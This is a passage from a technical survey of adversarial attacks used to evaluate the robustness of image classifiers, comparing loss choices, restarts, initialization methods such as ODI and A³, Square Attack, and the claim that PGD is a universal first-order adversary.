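MD's cosine step-size schedule starts at 2ε and restarts when the second stage begins. A targeted version replaces z_w with z_t. Ma and colleagues tested both versions on 17 CIFAR-10 defences, six of which are in the following table. The second column gives the lowest accuracy under four earlier untargeted attacks. The attacks in the last three columns use 100 steps for each target class.

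| Network | Best earlier attack | MD | Targeted margin | Targeted DLR | Targeted MD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial interpolation | 50.85% | 45.07% | 66.30% | 37.53% | 37.54% |
| Sensible adversarial learning | 46.32% | 39.91% | 48.40% | 35.94% | 34.87% |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 44.73% | 39.39% | 57.51% | 38.55% | 37.03% |
| Feature scattering | 44.89% | 42.16% | 43.37% | 37.29% | 36.72% |
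| TRADES | 53.66% | 52.74% | 52.61% | 52.53% | 52.51% |
| WideResNet-28-10, extra unlabelled data | 60.88% | 59.77% | 59.74% | 59.58% | 59.55% |

MD was stronger than all four earlier attacks on each of the 17 networks, and by more than two points on six of them. Most of this advantage disappears when the attacks are targeted. Targeted DLR beat untargeted MD on every network, and targeted MD improved on targeted DLR by more than 0.1 points on only four.

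Targeting each class isn't enough by itself, though. The targeted margin attack left the adversarial-interpolation network with 66.30% accuracy, far more than the best untargeted attack did. It used a fixed step of ε/10, which works poorly on these networks. Ordinary PGD used the same step in the comparison with MD and left the feature-scattering network with 69.35% accuracy. Croce and Hein had lowered accuracy on that defence by ten points just by raising PGD's step from ε/10 to 2ε, so imbalanced gradients can't explain the whole difference between MD and PGD.

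Better evidence comes from a training experiment. Ma and colleagues suspected that label smoothing was responsible. Label smoothing assigns most of the probability to the correct class and splits the rest equally among the others, instead of assigning all of it to the correct class. This trains the network to give the wrong classes similar logits, which shrinks the gradients of those logits. Ma and colleagues trained the same architecture with and without label smoothing.

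| Training | Accuracy under PGD | Accuracy under MD |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Ordinary, with label smoothing | 10.86% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial | 45.32% | 44.70% |
| Adversarial, with label smoothing | 51.15% | 44.54% |

Label smoothing seems to add almost six points to the robustness of the adversarially trained network under PGD, but it adds nothing under MD. Three of the defences in the first table use label smoothing or something like it: adversarial interpolation, bilateral training and feature scattering.

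More computation doesn't solve the problem. A hundred restarts of 400-step PGD still left the adversarial-interpolation network at 70.70% accuracy, and adding momentum made PGD weaker on three of the four suspect networks.

### A guide that fades away

The guided adversarial margin attack (GAMA), by Sriramanan, Addepalli and colleagues (2020), in *Guided Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses*, tries to find the right class in a single run. It maximizes the margin between probabilities plus an extra term:

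p_w − p_y + λ Σᵢ (pᵢ − qᵢ)²

Here qᵢ is the probability of class i on the original image and pᵢ its probability on the altered one. The weight λ starts at 50 and falls steadily to zero over the first 25 of 100 steps. The attack then maximizes the margin alone.

The extra term rewards any change in the probabilities, whichever class gains. Its gradient is 2λ Σᵢ (pᵢ − qᵢ)∇ₓpᵢ, so a class that has already gained a lot is weighted more heavily. Sriramanan and colleagues compare this to momentum. At the original image, every difference pᵢ − qᵢ is zero and so is the term's gradient, so the attack needs to start elsewhere. GAMA starts at a random corner of the box.

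It does well for its cost. On ten CIFAR-10 networks, a single run came within 0.4 points of a margin attack that made a separate run for each of the five likeliest wrong classes. On the TRADES network, Sriramanan and colleagues also added the parts of the attack one at a time:

| 100-step attack, one run | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| PGD with cross-entropy | 55.61% |
| PGD with the logit margin | 54.19% |
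| PGD with the probability margin | 53.94% |
| The same, with the fading term | 53.73% |
| Full GAMA | 53.29% |

The fading term gives the attack its name but lowers accuracy by only 0.21 points, about a tenth of the total drop. Replacing cross-entropy with the probability margin accounts for most of the gain, and the corner start seems to account for most of the rest. These results come from only one network, and the fading term may help more on others. With 10 steps instead of 100, the term didn't help.

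### Switching losses during a run

The simplest way to combine losses is to use them one after another. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* splits 100 steps of ordinary PGD into two or three equal stages, each with a different loss, and starts each stage where the last one ended. On all 25 networks tested, across CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, using cross-entropy, then the margin loss, then DLR lowered accuracy by 0.4 to 2.7 points more than the best of the three losses alone.

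The losses have to differ. Switching between the margin loss and DLR changed accuracy by at most 0.06 points compared with the margin loss alone, since both push mainly towards the highest wrong class. The order matters as well, as these CIFAR-10 results show:

| Network | Cross-entropy only | Margin only | 50 steps of each, run separately | Cross-entropy, then margin | Margin, then cross-entropy |
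|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 52.24% | 52.59% | 50.75% | 50.29% | 50.95% |
| WideResNet-28-10, extra unlabelled data | 62.09% | 60.86% | 60.18% | 60.00% | 60.27% |
| TRADES | 55.47% | 54.21% | 53.68% | 53.45% | 53.76% |

The fourth column counts an image as broken if either of two separate 50-step runs, one with each loss, breaks it. On 12 of the 15 CIFAR-10 networks, this accounts for more than half of the staged attack's improvement over the best single loss, evidently because the two losses break different images. Carrying the perturbation over from one stage to the next adds between 0.1 and 0.5 points. Maximizing a weighted sum of the two losses works less well than either running them separately or using them in stages.

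The three-class example suggests why an attack should start with cross-entropy. From the original image, cross-entropy leads the attack towards class 2, the one within reach, because it accounts for how steeply each class's logit can rise. The attack can then use the margin loss to concentrate on that class.

The same study suggests that GAMA and MD may work only because they too change their loss partway through. With matching step-size schedules, switching among the three standard losses beat GAMA on 11 of 15 CIFAR-10 networks and MD on 13, mostly by less than 0.2 points. But those 15 networks include none of the six on which MD had its largest advantage, and there is evidence against the idea on one of those six, the adversarial-interpolation network. Ma and colleagues ran MD on it without the second stage, so the loss never changed, and still broke 44.53% of the images, compared with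 45.18% for the full attack and about 17% for PGD. On that network, the single-term loss and the large early steps account for nearly all of MD's advantage over PGD.

The two-stage probability-margin attack of Xie and colleagues combines the two ideas. One of its first-stage losses is −p_y, whose gradient is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by p_y. Because p_y is positive, a signed step is the same for both losses. A run that starts with −p_y is therefore equivalent to one that uses cross-entropy first and then the probability margin.

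### What the extra strength costs

Results on the public TRADES network at ε = 0.031 are available for several of these attacks, so we can compare how much computation they use. The second column gives the maximum number of gradients each attack may compute per image.

| Attack | Gradients per image | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PGD with cross-entropy | 100 | 55.61% |
| Ordinary PGD, tuned, 180 runs | 180,000 | 53.70% |
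| Three losses in turn, fixed step | 100 | 53.41% |
| MD | 100 | 53.36% |
| GAMA | 100 | 53.29% |
| Targeted APGD with DLR, nine classes | 900 | 53.10% |
| MultiTargeted, 20 runs per class | 180,000 | 53.07% |

Here, 100 well-directed steps lower accuracy more than 180,000 ordinary ones. The three attacks that achieve this in a single run all start with one loss and finish with another, which moves some images towards a class that the margin loss alone would have missed. This adds almost no computation per step. Targeting every class in turn is more thorough and lowers accuracy by another 0.2 points, but it takes nine times as much computation.

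The number of runs grows with the number of classes. A complete MultiTargeted attack on ImageNet would need 999 runs per image, so in practice experimenters target only a few classes. Sriramanan and colleagues built a version of GAMA that targets the five most likely wrong classes, and found it only slightly stronger than ordinary GAMA on CIFAR-10 but much stronger on ImageNet.

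## Random restarts and the choice of starting point

One way to make repeated attacks differ is to target a different class in each run. An older and simpler way is to start each run of the same attack from a new random point in the allowed region. Most authors count the first run as a restart, so "20 restarts" usually means 20 runs.

### Counting the worst case for each image

When an attack is run several times, an image counts as robust only if every run fails to break it. Suppose one run breaks only the first of three images and another breaks only the second. Accuracy is 67% under each run, so averaging the runs or reporting only the more successful one also gives 67%. But together the runs have broken two of the three images, so robust accuracy is at most 33%.

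Recent papers use both the worst result over several runs and the average. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* takes the worst of three runs for each image. *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025), which compares two kinds of vision transformer, averages attack success over several runs in its main results. Its second test, with three random starts per image, gave higher success rates on every dataset, but the same kind of transformer remained more vulnerable.

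Taking the worst case over restarts overstates an attack's success if the classifier behaves randomly. A classifier that errs on an unaltered image 1% of the time has a 63% chance of erring at least once in 100 attempts, even if the attack does nothing. *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (2023) avoids this by using the same fixed set of noise vectors in every attack.

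### How many runs are enough

Let p be the probability that one run from a random start breaks a given image. The starts are independent, so all R runs fail with probability (1 − p)^R, and at least one succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)^R

If each run from a random starting point has an independent 1% chance of finding an adversarial example, the chance that at least one run succeeds is 18% with 20 runs, 95% with 299, and nearly 100% with 1,000.

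On the curved two-pixel model from earlier sections, we can calculate p exactly. With very small steps, a run reaches the adversarial corner if δ₁ + δ₂ is above −0.05 at the start, and otherwise gets stuck in the opposite corner. About 72% of the box is above this threshold. At least one run therefore succeeds about 92% of the time with two random starts, and about 98% of the time with three.

On a real test set, p varies from image to image. Consider 100 images, of which 40 have p = 0.9, five have p = 0.1, five have p = 0.001, and 50 have no adversarial example at all. The expected accuracy after R runs is the average of (1 − p)^R over the images:

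| Runs | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 63.5% |
| 10 | 56.7% |
| 20 | 55.5% |
| 50 | 54.8% |
| 100 | 54.5% |
| 1,000 | 51.8% |
| 10,000 | 50.0% |

The first runs break most of the easy images, so the remaining images increasingly have a small p, and each further run breaks fewer of them. Going from 50 to 100 runs lowers accuracy by only 0.3 points, but the true robust accuracy is another 4.5 points lower. An experimenter could easily conclude from the small drop that the attack had converged.

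Some images may also have p = 0 even though adversarial examples exist, because no starting point leads this attack to them. More restarts won't help on these images, but a different loss or step size might.

### MNIST and CIFAR-10

Mądry and colleagues measured the effect of steps and restarts on their adversarially trained MNIST network, which classifies 98.8% of unaltered images correctly. They used ε = 0.3 and a step size of 0.01.

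| Steps | Runs | Gradients per image | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | 40 | 93.2% |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 91.8% |
| 40 | 20 | 800 | 90.4% |
| 100 | 20 | 2,000 | 89.3% |

At 100 steps, the first run lowers accuracy by 7.0 points and the next 19 together lower it by only 2.5 more, as expected if p varies widely. Longer runs also help. A black pixel can brighten by at most 0.3, which takes 30 steps of 0.01, so a 40-step run has only ten spare steps if some go in the wrong direction.

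Accuracy on this network keeps falling slowly as the number of runs grows. With 1,000 tuned steps per run, Gowal and colleagues measured 88.49% accuracy after 180 runs and 88.21% after 1,800. In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) tested their own adversarially trained MNIST network on 1,000 images. Its accuracy was 92.7% after one run of 200 steps and 88.0% after 10,000 runs. Accuracy fell much more for networks trained with logit pairing, a defence that distorts the loss.

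Restarts strengthen the attack less on CIFAR-10. On Mądry and colleagues' network, ten tuned runs of 20 steps reduced accuracy to 45.18%, and 180 runs of 1,000 steps reduced it to 44.51%. The second attack computed 900 times as many gradients and lowered accuracy by only 0.67 percentage points more. Gowal and colleagues studied four CIFAR-10 networks, and on each one accuracy stopped falling as they added runs.

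This is probably because the CIFAR-10 networks are closer to linear inside the box than the MNIST network, as the previous section described. On a linear model with two classes, every run moves toward the same corner, so p is either 0 or 1 and a second run is useless. With more classes, the starting point can still determine which wrong class the attack moves toward, but targeting each class in turn is a more direct way to cover them than restarting. On the less linear MNIST network, different starts can lead to different maxima.

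One CIFAR-10 result seems to contradict this pattern, but part of the drop in accuracy probably comes from the choice of test images. *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) reports that its network had 57.2% accuracy under a single 100-step run and 52.9% in an outside evaluation with 1,000 runs. The outside evaluation used only 1,000 test images, which gives a standard error of about 1.6 points. *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (2022) later reported 54.92% accuracy under AutoAttack for what appears to be the same network on the full test set.

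### Dividing a budget between steps and restarts

An experimenter who can afford B gradients per image can make B/K runs of K steps. Longer runs raise p but leave time for fewer of them. If p(K) is the success probability of a K-step run, the best K maximizes

1 − (1 − p(K))^(B/K)

When p is small, this is nearly the same as maximizing p(K)/K, so doubling the number of steps is worthwhile only if it more than doubles p. Here is a made-up example with B = 1,000:

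| Steps per run | Success probability of one run | Runs | Success probability of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.02 | 50 | 64% |
| 50 | 0.08 | 20 | 81% |
| 100 | 0.10 | 10 | 65% |

Runs of 20 steps stop too early, and runs of 100 steps spend half their time on small improvements. In practice nobody knows p(K) in advance, and it differs between images. Gowal and colleagues say it is unclear how best to divide the budget between steps and restarts. They suggest tuning the optimizer, loss and step size with a single run, then making as many runs as the budget allows.

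This order makes sense because the benefit of restarts depends on p. If poor settings give p = 0.001, the chance that at least one of 100 runs succeeds is less than 10%. If better settings raise p to 0.05, that chance is more than 99%.

Some experimenters save computation by shortening the runs. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) cuts its attacks from 100 steps to 40, arguing that attacks on vulnerable images usually succeed early and that more steps rarely help on other images. The low step counts that Doldo and colleagues recorded for successful attacks support the claim about early success. But on Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, going from 40 steps to 100 fooled the network on another 1.4% of the images, so shorter runs can miss vulnerable images on some networks.

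Instead of using restarts, *WITCHcraft* (Chiang, Geiping and colleagues, 2019) randomizes the step size within a run, which takes less computation than restarting. The paper reports better results than ordinary PGD on MNIST and CIFAR-10 for the same amount of computation.

Restarts may matter less when the aim is only to rank models. *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (2026) ranked 20 image encoders by how they responded to 10-step PGD, and found a rank correlation above 0.97 between the rankings from one restart and from five. In adversarial training, Mądry and colleagues saw no benefit in running PGD several times per batch, since each image gets a new random start each time it comes up.

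### Why random pixels give similar outputs

Two random starting points can differ at almost every pixel and still look nearly the same to the network. Suppose that all 3,072 entries of a logit's gradient have the same size, g. To first order, uniform random noise between −ε and ε changes that logit by an amount with standard deviation

gε · √(3072/3) = 32gε

Suppose a logit is approximately linear in an image's 3,072 input values, with a gradient of magnitude g in each. Adding uniform random noise between -ε and ε to every value typically changes the logit by about 32gε. An attacker who chooses every sign correctly can change it by 3,072gε, 96 times as much. All the runs therefore begin with about the same logits and often move toward the same wrong class.

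Tashiro, Song and Ermon (2020), in *Diversity Can Be Transferred*, proposed choosing starting points by their outputs instead. Their method, output-diversified initialization (ODI), prepares each run as follows:

1. Choose a random point in the box, and draw a random weight wᵢ between −1 and 1 for each class.
2. Take two signed steps of size ε that increase Σᵢ wᵢzᵢ, projecting back into the box after each.
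3. Start the ordinary attack from the resulting point.

A positive weight tends to raise a class's logit, and a negative weight tends to lower it. Each run draws new weights, so it starts with a different pattern of logits. The weights don't depend on the true label, so some runs start with the classifier more confident in the right answer.

Tashiro and colleagues checked that ODI works as intended by generating ten starting points for each of 100 CIFAR-10 images and measuring the distances between the starting points' logits. The average distance was 0.38 for uniform random starts and 6.41 for ODI. Two steps of ordinary PGD gave only 0.43, because PGD pushes every start in much the same direction.

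They then compared the two kinds of start using PGD with the margin loss. They ran each attack 20 times and counted the two ODI steps towards the number of steps in each run.

| Network | Steps per run | Random pixels | ODI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST | 40 | 90.31% | 90.21% |
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 20 | 46.06% | 44.45% |
| ResNet-152 with denoising layers, ImageNet | 50 | 43.5% | 42.3% |

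On CIFAR-10, ODI used at most 400 gradients per image and beat the 44.51% that Gowal and colleagues had reached with 180,000. A tuned version with 20 runs of 150 steps reached 44.00%, slightly below the best result from targeting every class.

ODI hardly helps on MNIST. Tashiro and colleagues suggest that the other two models are more nonlinear, so diverse pixels would be less likely to produce diverse outputs. This is hard to reconcile with Gowal and colleagues' finding that CIFAR-10 networks behave more linearly than MNIST networks inside the box. A simpler explanation is that random starts already lead to different maxima on MNIST, so ODI has less to correct.

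The first ODI run is sometimes worse than the first ordinary run, because a single random direction may be a bad one. The method helps over several runs, when at least one direction is likely to be useful. Tashiro and colleagues also tried a targeted loss for the two initial steps, and in PGD this worked slightly better than random weights.

On six other CIFAR-10 defences, 20 runs from random starting points in pixel space lowered accuracy by 0.4 to 3.2 points compared with a single run. Twenty runs with ODI lowered it by a further 0.8 to 17.0 points. ODI also moved the third-ranked defence to last place, while ordinary restarts left the ranking unchanged.

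The minimum-norm attack FAB samples its starting points at half the distance of the smallest successful perturbation found so far, according to *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*.

### Adaptive Auto Attack

ODI draws its directions at random, even when the same kind of direction keeps succeeding. Liu and colleagues ran it 50 times on each of 11 defended networks and recorded the weights that led to success. On most networks, these weights tended to be negative for the true class and positive for the class that replaced it, as expected. On networks trained with feature scattering or adversarial interpolation, the weights for the true class also tended to be positive, so the successful runs usually began by strengthening the correct answer.

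Their method, Adaptive Auto Attack (A³), learns these tendencies during the evaluation. The first run uses ordinary ODI. A³ then adds up the weights from all the successful attacks and keeps the sign of each total. In later runs, it draws the true class's weight from a range that favours the learned sign, sets the weight of one randomly chosen class to 0.8 or −0.8 according to that class's learned sign, and draws the remaining weights at random.

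A³ also stops attacking images that seem unlikely to yield adversarial examples. Before each new run, it sorts the images by margin loss and drops those with the lowest values. It drops none at first, then raises the share by 10 percentage points per run up to 90%, and more slowly after that up to 97%. Meanwhile, the length of a run grows from 25 steps to 50. Dropped images count as robust, so wrongly dropping one can only raise the measured accuracy, which remains a valid upper bound on the true robust accuracy.

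The loss is a reasonable guide to which images to drop. Liu and colleagues identified the images that ODI could break within 2,000 steps, then attacked the networks again and tracked how those images ranked by loss. After 100 steps, the ones not yet broken were in the top 60%, and later they were within the top 5%.

One experiment compared several versions of PGD, each with the same budget of five 100-step runs per image, to measure what each part contributes. The last column shows the version that combines learned directions with dropping.

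| CIFAR-10 network | Random pixels | ODI | Learned directions | Learned directions and dropping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistency of excitation | 60.65% | 59.74% | 59.65% | 59.51% |
| Self-adaptive training | 54.29% | 53.49% | 53.34% | 53.26% |
| Feature scattering | 52.98% | 38.56% | 37.92% | 36.75% |

Most of the improvement comes from replacing random pixels with ODI. On the first two networks, learning the directions and dropping images each contribute between 0.08 and 0.15 points.

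Liu and colleagues also tried reversing the learned directions, which should give the worst possible starts. On the self-adaptive network, reversed directions reduced accuracy to 53.59% with 150 steps per image, lower than random pixels did with 500. On most networks, the direction seems to matter less than starting far from the original image. ODI's large steps push most pixel values to the edge of the box, and the GAMA attack also gained from starting at a random corner, so some of ODI's advantage may not come from diverse outputs. The direction matters much more on a few unusual defences. On the adversarial-interpolation network, accuracy was 55.47% with reversed directions, 42.52% with random ones and 40.01% with learned ones.

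The full attack reduced accuracy more than AutoAttack did on all 35 CIFAR-10 networks and all 12 CIFAR-100 networks in the main comparison, by about 0.1 points on average. The PGD and ODI columns below come from four runs of 25 steps, and the last two columns give the total number of gradients for the whole test set.

| CIFAR-10 network | PGD | ODI | AutoAttack | A³ | Gradients, AutoAttack | Gradients, A³ |
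|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 54.02% | 53.31% | 53.08% | 53.01% | 10.4 million | 1.8 million |
| Margin-maximizing training | 47.78% | 42.42% | 41.51% | 41.27% | 8.6 million | 1.7 million |
| Feature scattering | 54.63% | 42.91% | 36.62% | 36.31% | 8.2 million | 5.4 million |
| Adversarial interpolation | 66.72% | 49.35% | 36.45% | 36.21% | 8.5 million | 5.5 million |

A³ computes about a fifth as many gradients as AutoAttack on average, but about two-thirds as many on the last two networks. Liu and colleagues describe A³ as ten times faster, but they compare forward passes, many of which AutoAttack uses for the gradient-free Square Attack.

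## Is PGD a universal first-order adversary?

Better losses, step sizes and starting points lower the measured accuracy of ordinary adversarially trained networks by only a few percentage points. Mądry and colleagues expected something like this in 2017, when they described PGD as a "universal" first-order adversary, meaning that no other gradient-based attack would do much better. If so, a network that withstands PGD should withstand every other gradient-based attack.

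### The argument

Their case has four steps:

1. From many random starts, PGD reaches many different local maxima of the loss, and the loss is about equally high at all of them.
2. Other attacks that use only the gradient of the loss will therefore not find much better maxima.
3. A network trained to resist PGD will therefore resist all first-order attacks.
4. Practical attacks are first-order, because first-order methods solve most optimization problems in machine learning. Resistance to PGD therefore protects a network against all current attacks.

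The first step comes from experiments. Mądry and colleagues call the second step a conjecture and acknowledge that isolated maxima with much higher loss may exist. They argue only that first-order methods would have trouble finding them.

Mądry and colleagues compare restricting the attacker to first-order information with a restriction used in cryptography. An attacker with unlimited time could try every possible key, so cryptographers usually consider only attackers whose computing time grows at most polynomially with the length of the key.

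The analogy is loose. The cryptographic definition covers every algorithm that runs within the time limit, and cryptographers often prove that anyone who broke a scheme could also solve a problem that experts believe is hard. The evidence about PGD comes from running one algorithm many times.

Restricting an attacker to first-order information also doesn't limit how much it can compute. With ε = 8/255, each pixel value in a standard image file has at most 17 possible values inside the box, so an attacker could in principle run the classifier on every allowed image. This search counts as a first-order attack because it uses only the model's outputs, and it would find any adversarial example that such a file can store. The conjecture therefore makes sense only for attacks that use a realistic amount of computation.

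### The landscape experiments

To explore the loss inside the box, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of five test images from MNIST and five from CIFAR-10, continuing each run until the loss levelled off. They did this for both normally and adversarially trained networks. For each image and network, the final losses fell in a narrow range with no outliers. The losses were much lower on the adversarially trained networks.

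For these ten images, the evidence is strong. If even 0.003% of random starts led to a much better maximum, 100,000 runs would find it with 95% probability. But five images per dataset is a small sample. If 5% of a dataset's images had outlying maxima, a random sample of five would include none of them 77% of the time.

The researchers also checked that the runs were not all ending at the same maximum. The maxima were about as far apart as random points in the box, and the angles between the perturbations were close to 90°. Random directions in thousands of dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular, so the perturbations had little more in common than random ones would. Along the straight line between two maxima, the loss fell towards the middle and rose again, but stayed well above the loss at a random point.

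These angles are hard to reconcile with a later result. Gowal and colleagues found that adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks behave almost linearly, in which case most runs should push a given pixel value in the same direction. Mądry and colleagues describe the angles for all their networks together, so the description may fit some networks better than others.

### Similar losses can hide different predictions

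Even if every PGD run ends with nearly the same loss, some may fool the classifier and others may not. A misclassified image has a true-class probability of at most 0.5, so its cross-entropy is at least log 2, or 0.69. With ten classes, a correctly classified image has a true-class probability of at least 0.1, so its cross-entropy is at most log 10, or 2.30. Between 0.69 and 2.30, the loss alone does not determine whether the prediction is right.

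In the MNIST restart test of Mądry and colleagues, the first 100-step run failed and a later one succeeded on 2.5% of the images. Runs with similar losses can therefore have different outcomes when those losses lie near the decision boundary.

A small study from August 2026, *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, also concludes that loss is a poor guide to robustness, but its main comparison is misleading. It compared two small networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of greyscale clothing images, one against PGD at ε = 0.1 and the other at ε = 0.2. For each network, it recorded the loss at every step of a 20-step attack on 3,000 correctly classified images. The loss curves looked alike, with average final losses of 0.388 and 0.440.

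| Trained at | Accuracy under PGD, ε = 0.1 | Accuracy under PGD, ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.1 | 72.98% | 8.35% |
| ε = 0.2 | 75.26% | 68.24% |

The study contrasts the networks' similar losses with their 60-point difference in accuracy at ε = 0.2. But it recorded those losses at ε = 0.1, where the accuracies differ by only 2.3 points, so similar losses would be expected. The results do show that testing networks at one ε can reveal little about their robustness at a larger ε.

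The networks differed in the cosine similarity between successive gradients, which at the first step averaged 0.758 for the network trained at ε = 0.1 and 0.198 for the one trained at ε = 0.2. The study concludes that a robust network doesn't need stable gradients. However, it measured robustness only with PGD, which rapidly changing gradients can make less effective. Supporting the conclusion would require testing the networks with a different kind of attack.

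### PGD with one loss is not every first-order attack

The landscape experiments used only cross-entropy, but a first-order attacker can also use the margin loss, target each class in turn, or switch losses during a run. On the TRADES network, GAMA beat tuned PGD with a tiny fraction of the computation.

Even Mądry and colleagues report that, on their MNIST network, a single 40-step run of a targeted attack lowered accuracy by half a percentage point more than ordinary PGD did with the same number of steps.

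Such results don't refute the conjecture as worded, because it concerns how high a loss the attacks reach. An attack can break more images without finding higher maxima, so PGD could come close to the highest possible cross-entropy on every image and still miss many adversarial examples. The conjecture therefore doesn't imply that a network resists all first-order attacks.

### A gradient-free attack on MNIST

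If PGD made nearly the best possible use of gradients, an attack without gradients should do no better. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, introduced an attack that needs only the classifier's output scores. Under L∞, it works as follows:

1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, shifting each stripe's colour channels up or down by ε at random.
2. Choose a square at a random position. In each colour channel, set every value in the square to ε above the original or every value to ε below it, choosing the direction at random, and clip to the pixel range.
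3. Keep the change if it increases the margin loss, and otherwise undo it.
4. Repeat with squares that become smaller on a fixed schedule, and stop when the classifier errs.

Shrinking the squares in Square Attack has much the same purpose as shrinking the step size in PGD. Square Attack always tries perturbations at the corners of the allowed box, so it doesn't need a gradient to reach them.

Three studies tested attacks on the public challenge network that Mądry and colleagues trained for MNIST, at ε = 0.3. Croce and Hein reported the results for APGD and for a single run of Square Attack, Andriushchenko and colleagues reported those for 50 runs of Square Attack, and Gowal and colleagues reported those for tuned PGD.

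| Attack | Maximum computation per image | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| APGD with cross-entropy, 1 run | 100 gradients | 90.57% |
| APGD with targeted DLR, 9 classes | 900 gradients | 90.57% |
| APGD with DLR, 5 runs | 500 gradients | 89.75% |
| Tuned PGD, 50 runs of 100 steps | 5,000 gradients | 89.03% |
| Square Attack, 1 run | 5,000 queries | 88.56% |
| Square Attack, 50 runs | 1 million queries | 88.25% |
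| Tuned PGD, 1,800 runs of 1,000 steps | 1.8 million gradients | 88.21% |

A query is a single forward pass, so it takes less computation than a gradient. Square Attack with 5,000 queries therefore does better than tuned PGD with 5,000 gradients while using less computation. Adding AutoAttack's three gradient-based attacks to Square Attack lowers accuracy on this network only from 88.56% to 88.50%.

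But with enough restarts, PGD lowers the network's accuracy slightly more than Square Attack does. When Gowal and colleagues combined all their attacks, accuracy fell to 88.18%, only three images in 10,000 lower than with tuned PGD alone. This network shows that PGD can be very inefficient at finding adversarial examples even when it is able to find them.

A different MNIST network has a proven robust accuracy of at least 93.32%. Croce and Hein measured 94.77% with the best version of APGD they tried, 93.97% with Square Attack and 93.96% with AutoAttack. APGD therefore overestimated the true value by at least 0.8 points, and Square Attack by at most 0.65.

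Square Attack loses its advantage on ordinary adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, where gradients are evidently far more useful. On Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, Square Attack left accuracy at 53.10%, while targeted APGD lowered it to 44.28%.

### The same network under L2

PGD does much worse on MNIST when the threat model changes. Mądry and colleagues tested their L∞-trained network with L2 attacks and reported considerable resistance, even at an L2 limit of 4.5, where the changes could confuse a person. Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked the L∞-trained MNIST network with both PGD and an L2 version of Square Attack:

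| L2 limit | PGD, 1 run | PGD, 10 runs | PGD, 100 runs | Square Attack, 1 run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 79.6% | 67.4% | 59.8% | 16.7% |
| 2.5 | 69.2% | 51.3% | 36.0% | 2.4% |
| 3.0 | 57.6% | 29.8% | 12.7% | 0.6% |

At a perturbation limit of 2.5, a hundred runs of PGD still miss adversarial examples on at least a third of the images. The network has almost no robustness to perturbations of these sizes, so it appeared resistant in the 2017 results because the attack was weak.

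The cause is probably the same insensitivity to dark pixels in the first layer that made SLIDE fail on MNIST. When Mądry and colleagues inspected this layer, they found that the network used only three of its 32 filters, each with a single nonzero weight. Such a filter computes

max(0, ax − b)

for a pixel value x and constants a and b. Its output is zero until the pixel is brighter than b/a, and so is its gradient. This protects dark pixels from L∞ attacks, which can't brighten them enough to pass the threshold.

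An L2 limit of 2.5 would let an attacker turn six pixels from black to white, but the gradient doesn't show which six to choose. Random starts rarely help, since a random L2 perturbation of this size changes a typical pixel of a 28 × 28 image by only about 0.09. The L2 version of Square Attack concentrates large changes in small areas of the image, so it can push pixels past the threshold without using the gradient.

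This is an example of gradient masking, in which adversarial examples exist but the network's gradients don't help an attack find them. Here it arose in a network trained against PGD, without any attempt to hide gradients.

### What convergence theory can show

The experiments leave open how close a given PGD run is to a local maximum. Wang, Ma and colleagues proposed a measure of this in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training* (2021), called the first-order stationary condition (FOSC). With g for the gradient at the current perturbation δ, it is

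FOSC = max of gᵀ(δ′ − δ) over all allowed perturbations δ′

This is the largest increase in loss that the linear approximation predicts for any move within the allowed set. It is never negative, because staying at δ gives zero. For an L∞ box, ignoring the pixel range, *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) gives the closed form

FOSC = ε‖g‖₁ − gᵀδ

It is zero only if each pixel value either has a zero gradient or has moved the full distance ε in the direction of its gradient.

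The curved two-pixel model, m = −0.3 + 3δ₁ − δ₂ + 40δ₁δ₂ with ε = 0.1, shows what the measure can and can't detect. The table uses m as the loss, and the classifier errs when m is positive.

| Perturbation | Gradient of m | FOSC | m |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), the original image | (3, −1) | 0.4 | −0.3 |
| (0.1, −0.1), the FGSM step | (−1, 3) | 0.8 | −0.3 |
| (−0.1, −0.1) | (−1, −5) | 0 | −0.1 |
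| (0.1, 0.1) | (7, 3) | 0 | 0.3 |

FOSC correctly shows that the FGSM step has not converged. But it is zero at both local maxima, and only the second fools the classifier. If the loss were concave, FOSC would be an upper bound on how far the current loss is below the maximum. For a neural network, a low value shows only that small moves won't raise the loss much. FOSC is also low when the gradient has vanished, even if the attack has barely changed the input.

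There are stronger guarantees for simplified networks. Deng, He and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Understanding the Dynamics of the First-Order Adversaries*, proved that, with high probability, projected gradient ascent gets close to a local maximum in a polynomial number of steps. In these networks, the gradient doesn't vanish inside the ball, so the attack keeps making progress until it reaches the surface. The surface has no saddle points, where the attack might stall, and a random start keeps the attack away from the local minima there. If ε is small enough, the surface has only one local maximum, so the attack finds the best perturbation in the whole ball.

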